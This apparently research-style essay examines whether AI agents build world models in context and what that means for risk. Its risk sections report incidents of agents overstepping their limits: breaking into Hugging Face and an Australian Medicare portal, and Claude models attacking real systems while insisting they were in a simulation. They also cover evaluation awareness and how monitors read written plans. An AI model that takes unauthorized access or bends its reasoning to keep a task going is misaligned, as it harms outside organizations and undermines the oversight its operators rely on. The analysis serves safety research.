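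The skeptics must explain where the program came from. Breadth-first search is decades old, and it can't be used on a grid of colors without first defining what the objects are, which facts belong in the state and how each action changes them. In ARC-AGI-3, the language model supplies all of this from a limited number of observations. The skeptics must also explain why results vary so much between models when the search stays the same, and why Sol and Astra now play nearly as well without a permanent program.

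Their opponents reply that writing a correct program from observations is itself building a world model. The program can make predictions about states nobody has visited, which is what a world model is for, and it would rank near the top of Andreas's scale. But if the network already has the model, it is odd that the network plays so much worse when the harness doesn't make it write the model down. This side also has to account for the replay tool, which is outside the network and kept the program consistent. When Opus revised its program for ar25 without replaying the history, it broke rules it had previously got right and apparently didn't notice.

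Memory also comes from outside the network. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Astra learned around action 2,600 that players slide on ice until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the conversation at least 20 times, Astra used that rule in a new ice maze. The search found a 38-action route, and every prediction along it was correct. The rule was still in the file, but Astra had written it there and had to recognize that it applied.

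The two sides are partly answering different questions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition concerns activity inside a network, so no file can satisfy it. A program with correct rules shows that the network could extract those rules from the evidence, but not that it holds them all at once in a form it can use for its next move. That distinction hardly matters for predicting what an agent will do, because the agent acts on the file. It is fairest to credit the language model with most of the model-building, the replay tool with some of it, and the search program with most of the planning. The search program's share is smaller in Schema than in Lehrach's matches, because Schema's agent chooses the goals of each search and designs its own experiments.

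### Hidden facts, chance and other people

A program is easiest to correct when the agent can see everything that matters. In card games, the agent can't see the other players' cards, so Lehrach's method needs a second function that proposes a complete hidden history, including those cards. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires a similar function. Tests can check whether the proposed history would have produced what the player saw, but not how likely that history is, which a poker player also needs to know.

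The game records used for the card-game table also revealed every hidden card afterwards. When Lehrach's group withheld this information, the share of guesses that fitted new observations fell from 100% to 67% in Bargaining and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy. Performance against Gemini held up anyway, but this may reflect Gemini's play more than the quality of the programs.

Chance causes a different problem. Suppose the lock in the six rooms jams once in ten tries. A correct program predicts that the door will open, so when the lock jams, an exact replay counts the prediction as an error. The agent may then invent a reason for the jam and add it to the program. Lehrach's group avoid this by treating chance as another player, whose moves are the dice rolls and card draws, so that everything else stays predictable. This works only if the agent can tell afterwards which random outcome occurred.

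Other people's actions are harder to capture in a written world model than dice rolls. A game limits its players to legal moves, and the search can consider them all. But in a company's computer system, a colleague may rename a folder while the agent is working. The agent's prediction then fails, and it can't easily tell whether its rule is wrong or someone else has acted.

Some environments have too many rules to write out as a program. Schema kept its program compact in MazeBench. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, compared with 6,133 lines of notes in a version that used prose, because one general rule replaced many separate remarks. Schema finished with 33 of the 100 gems, slightly more than the median of the 50 best human players. But people designed MazeBench with rules that fit in a program. No short program predicts how a customer will answer an email. A learned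 simulator such as Qwen-AgentWorld can approximate the reply, but without the exactness that makes a program worth searching.

Search also makes a program's remaining errors more harmful. Suppose the six-room program contains one false link, from Tiv to Zin. An agent wandering at random might not run into the error for a long time. A breadth-first search will use it immediately, because Lorp, Tiv, Zin is the shortest plan in the program, four actions shorter than any that really works. So a program can pass every test on recorded moves and still lead an agent to play badly. In the six rooms, the agent would discover the error when its move from Tiv failed, after wasting only a few moves, but if the false rule concerned an action that can't be undone, the agent would discover it too late.

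## What this implies for the risk from AI agents

Better world models raise the risk of deliberate harm, because an agent with a harmful aim has to understand the system it is working in before it can do much damage there. They also lower the risk of accidents, since an agent with no harmful aim can do just as much damage by misunderstanding the system.

The argument for expecting deliberate harm has four premises:

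1. To do serious harm in deployment, an agent usually needs a plan that fits surroundings absent from its training.
2. Models can now build a world model of such surroundings in context.
3. They can use that world model to plan at length.
4. Some agents will pursue aims that their users did not set.

Premise 4 is about inclination, and the other three are about ability. METR, an independent evaluation group, similarly divides the question into means, motive and opportunity in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four premises leave out opportunity, which is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. Even if all four are true, the harm also depends on the agent's permissions and on whether anything would stop it.

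### Harm that needs a fitted plan

Anthropic's investigation of its own security tests shows why a memorized plan is often not enough. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Several of the model's approaches failed, and it had to find others that suited the services it had reached.

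However, an agent can cause some kinds of serious harm with almost no adaptation to its particular environment. For example, a command that deletes everything in a folder works the same way on most machines. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that had access to a user's computer, made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A human wrongdoer can also supply the plan. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models helped users commit fraud.

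So the premise is false for many accidents and much misuse. It is more plausible for harm that an agent has to sustain despite obstacles. METR's main concern is an example: a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. These agents would have to keep running inside one company's particular systems.

### World models and long plans in working systems

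The evidence that models can build world models in context is strong for games and weaker for working systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which does not state the rules of its games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, including credit for partly finished tasks. Near-perfect play in a world with fixed rules has arguably not carried over to ordinary software, although some of the failures may come from misread screens or misplaced clicks.

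A harmful agent doesn't need to succeed every time, though. If a plan works in one attempt out of eight and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will work with probability

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

This applies only where the agent can fail unnoticed and without harming its next attempt. It still means that the average score that customers want to know is a poor guide to the worst that many copies of an agent could do.

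Thirty-four hours of work is better evidence of persistence than of foresight, because an agent that responds to each new result can keep going for a day without planning more than a few steps ahead. The plans with more than a thousand actions came from planning problems in which nothing changed unexpectedly. But a limited planning horizon is only modest protection, because agents that observe the result of each action can get far with short plans and frequent corrections.

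In early 2026, the best objection was that agents were too clumsy. METR placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses an agent could exploit. He found many, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he also found frontier models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months, so the objection may not hold for models released since.

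### Aims that users did not set

Much of the public evidence about agents' inclination to misbehave comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. OpenAI rated two of the newest cases "critical", yet it discovered or disclosed them only months after they happened.

In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to solve a security test called ExploitGym. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes from the agents' messages to each other. They went ahead even though some had asked whether the plan was within scope and one had called it "arguably unauthorized", so they can't simply have been unaware that there was a boundary.

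But an agent can break into a company to finish an assigned test without having an aim of its own. Anthropic found no evidence in its own four incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case that sounds more worrying, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", but the phrase alone isn't enough to tell why the agent did so.

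The incidents therefore support a weaker version of premise 4, that some agents will use means their users did not authorize. Such agents could cause serious harm, but probably for less time than an agent with a lasting aim of its own, because an agent that oversteps to complete a task has no obvious reason to continue once the task is complete.

Inclination also varies with the conditions. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time and reasoning tokens, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the models had none of the cyber safeguards, system prompts or automatic review that the company uses in its products, and that a research prototype not intended for release was mainly responsible. CyberScoop quotes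 OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. Those settings don't change the weights, so most of the drop presumably reflects a weaker inclination rather than less skill.

### OpenAI's test of authorized scope

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. The table shows the results alongside those of related tests. Lower is better in every row.

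| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorized target | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Computer-use safety failures | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Computer-use safety failures, with automatic review | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Internal circumvention test | 0.29% | 0.00% |

Sol's 48% was measured without production safeguards. Astra is the more skilled attacker, scoring 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with Sol's 78.5%. Astra therefore oversteps less despite being more capable, which is unusually clear evidence that ability and overstepping can change independently.

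A violation rate of 0% is stronger evidence of safety when it comes from more runs. If a model has a probability r of committing a violation in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 100 runs and a true rate of 3%, that chance is still about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% with the same confidence takes about 1,000 runs without a violation.

The improvement also may not extend to other tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol, a much smaller change than the drop from 48% to zero. OpenAI also acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results can show, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra: The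 System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, disputes that some of the apparently better behavior is good news.

A single violation rate combines two kinds of failure. An agent may cross the boundary because it misunderstood where the boundary was, or it may cross it knowingly. Testers could separate the two by asking each agent, before it starts, which targets it may touch. Violations by agents that answered correctly would be much better evidence of a bad inclination.

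### A clean-up task in an unfamiliar file system

An agent with real permissions can be dangerous simply because its world model is false. Suppose an employee asks an agent to free at least 100 GB on a shared company disk. The agent may delete anything, and it finds four folders:

| Folder | Size | Last changed | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| projects | 220 GB | today | current work |
| export_tmp | 90 GB | last night | spreadsheets |
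| archive | 150 GB | two years ago | signed contracts |
| mirror | 150 GB | two years ago | the same signed contracts |

The obvious plan is to delete the files in "mirror". That would free enough space and seems to leave a copy of everything in "archive". The agent first compares the two folders file by file and finds that they match exactly.

But "mirror" is only a second name for "archive". An administrator added it years ago so that an old program could find the contracts. The disk holds one set of files, and deleting them under either name destroys them. The agent's mistake is in the state, where it has counted one set of files twice. Its transition rule is fine, because deleting one of two copies does leave the other.

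Comparing the contents of "mirror" and "archive" could not reveal whether they are the same folder, because the contents would match either way. The agent could find evidence in the disk usage, since the four folders add up to 610 GB but only 460 GB of the disk is in use, a difference of exactly 150 GB. It could also create an empty file in "mirror" and check whether it appears in "archive", which takes seconds and is easy to undo.

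Let q be the probability that the two folders are the same, L the cost of losing the contracts and c the cost of the test. The test is worth doing when

qL > c

If q is only 1% and replacing the contracts would take 1,000 hours, skipping the test adds ten hours of work on average. In most of the mazes and games, a wrong guess about the environment wastes only a few moves, so an agent that learned its habits there might test too little.

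Telling agents to ask before they do anything important may not help. OpenAI says Astra makes sensible assumptions about routine matters but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. An agent that believes it is deleting a spare copy has no reason to think the decision is consequential.

The harness can cause the same accident. Suppose the employee said at the start that "mirror" must stay, but the harness later summarized the conversation and left this out. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details. Its coding product now lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier text, which should make such accidents rarer. OpenAI also says earlier models sometimes treated a user's new message as a new goal and lost track of the original constraints.

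Now suppose a different agent knows the folders are the same and deletes the files anyway, because it cares only about reaching 100 GB. The deletion would look the same on the disk. An investigator could look for anything each agent wrote beforehand about the result it expected. A better test would be to rerun each agent from just before the deletion, with a line added to its prompt explaining what "mirror" is. That should stop the mistaken agent but not the indifferent one.

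More accurate information and a habit of testing would help an agent that causes harm by mistake, but they would make an agent that is indifferent to harm more effective. Backups and narrower permissions help in both cases.

### Skill and error in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic used reruns of this kind to investigate its incidents. In each incident, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models therefore had to weigh a false description of their environment against what they observed. Anthropic examined three of the four incidents in depth.

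| Model | What it concluded about its surroundings | How it behaved in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorized it |
| Internal research model | The internet was a full replica, until it realized otherwise and stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Everything was a simulation | Changed little when the signs of reality were clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable |

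Opus 4.7 mainly made a mistake about authorization. It assumed it was allowed to attack the real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. It was also reckless, because it almost never questioned or tested this assumption before attacking a company it believed to be real.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic reported that its models apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It has since concluded that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but apparently interpreted it in whatever way let the task continue, which Anthropic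 calls biased reasoning. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggests that Mythos 5 was in some cases less certain than it claimed.

This case shows that an agent's eagerness to finish can sustain a false belief, so a false world model and a bad inclination are not always separate explanations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

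In another test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened. We can't tell from the number of runs whether the model misjudged the scope or disregarded it.

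The Australian Medicare case leaves the same question open. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then obtained public and non-public data from a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

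To find that flaw, the agent had to model an unfamiliar system skillfully. It learned how the system responded, and even created a small test file and read it back, as a careful clean-up agent would. In its message to the government, OpenAI described what the agent did but not what the agent believed it was allowed to do. The agent may have treated anything it could reach as part of its research, or it may have recognized that the data was off limits and continued. Its failed attempt at the other agency suggests that it had already met one barrier, so it is less likely, though still possible, that it was completely unaware of any limits.

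OpenAI notified the Australian government of the breach on September 10, 83 days after it happened. The company had recorded it internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister criticized the company's response. When a plan needs many attempts, such a delay matters more than how far ahead the agent can plan.

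### Memory settings and arguments that expire

A test of dangerous ability should use the best harness that anyone is likely to give the model. Changing two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If evaluators had tested for a dangerous skill under the less favorable settings, they could have declared Sol incapable of something it could do in OpenAI's own products.

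Tests of a model's inclinations need to cover every setting where a company runs it, including internal ones. The production harness made OpenAI's models far less likely to attack infrastructure, so tests without it exaggerate the risk from ordinary use. But tests run only with the harness would have missed the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal testing.

A more basic problem is that evaluators can no longer get an answer from some tests. In June 2026, METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. The essay adds that evaluations use predefined environments, while deployment exposes models to unlimited possibilities.

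These difficulties weaken any safety argument that rests on what a model can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on such an argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The report also relies on claims about the models' alignment and the company's safeguards.

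In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, checking its reasoning without testing the models again.

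Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how fast a limit on ability can disappear. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, and a company could have argued that its agents were safe because they couldn't work out an unfamiliar environment. By September, Astra scored 62.7% under the less helpful of the two official harnesses. Such an argument can stop being valid even without a new model, since someone may give an existing one a better memory.

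Companies can set thresholds to warn them when such an argument is about to fail, but they may not notice when a model crosses one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

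Limits on ability are still among the best evidence available, because researchers can measure skill more reliably than inclination. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. A company that relies on a limit on ability should therefore say which test result would invalidate its safety argument, and repeat the test whenever the model or its harness changes.

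### Plans that must be written down

If an agent can't carry out a long plan without writing it down, overseers have a chance to read the plan before the agent acts. Xu and colleagues measured latent planning for this reason. They suggest that a complicated plan will usually leave a readable trace if the limits they found on star graphs also apply to other kinds of reasoning.

The trace would help a monitor catch accidents as much as bad aims. A monitor that reads "mirror is a spare copy, so the contracts are safe" can ask for a test before the agent deletes anything. If the agent reasoned silently and wrote only the delete command, the monitor would have to infer the mistake from the command alone.

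The protection is incomplete, because an agent can plan again after every action. Several short plans could then add up to a long one that the agent never wrote down, although its actions would still be visible. Models with more recurrent depth might also be able to plan further ahead silently. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

Overseers also have to judge whether the agent's description of its surroundings is true. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation, and much of its plan would have been harmless if that had been true. A monitor therefore needs to see the agent's observations as well as its reasoning, so it can check the world model the plan depends on.
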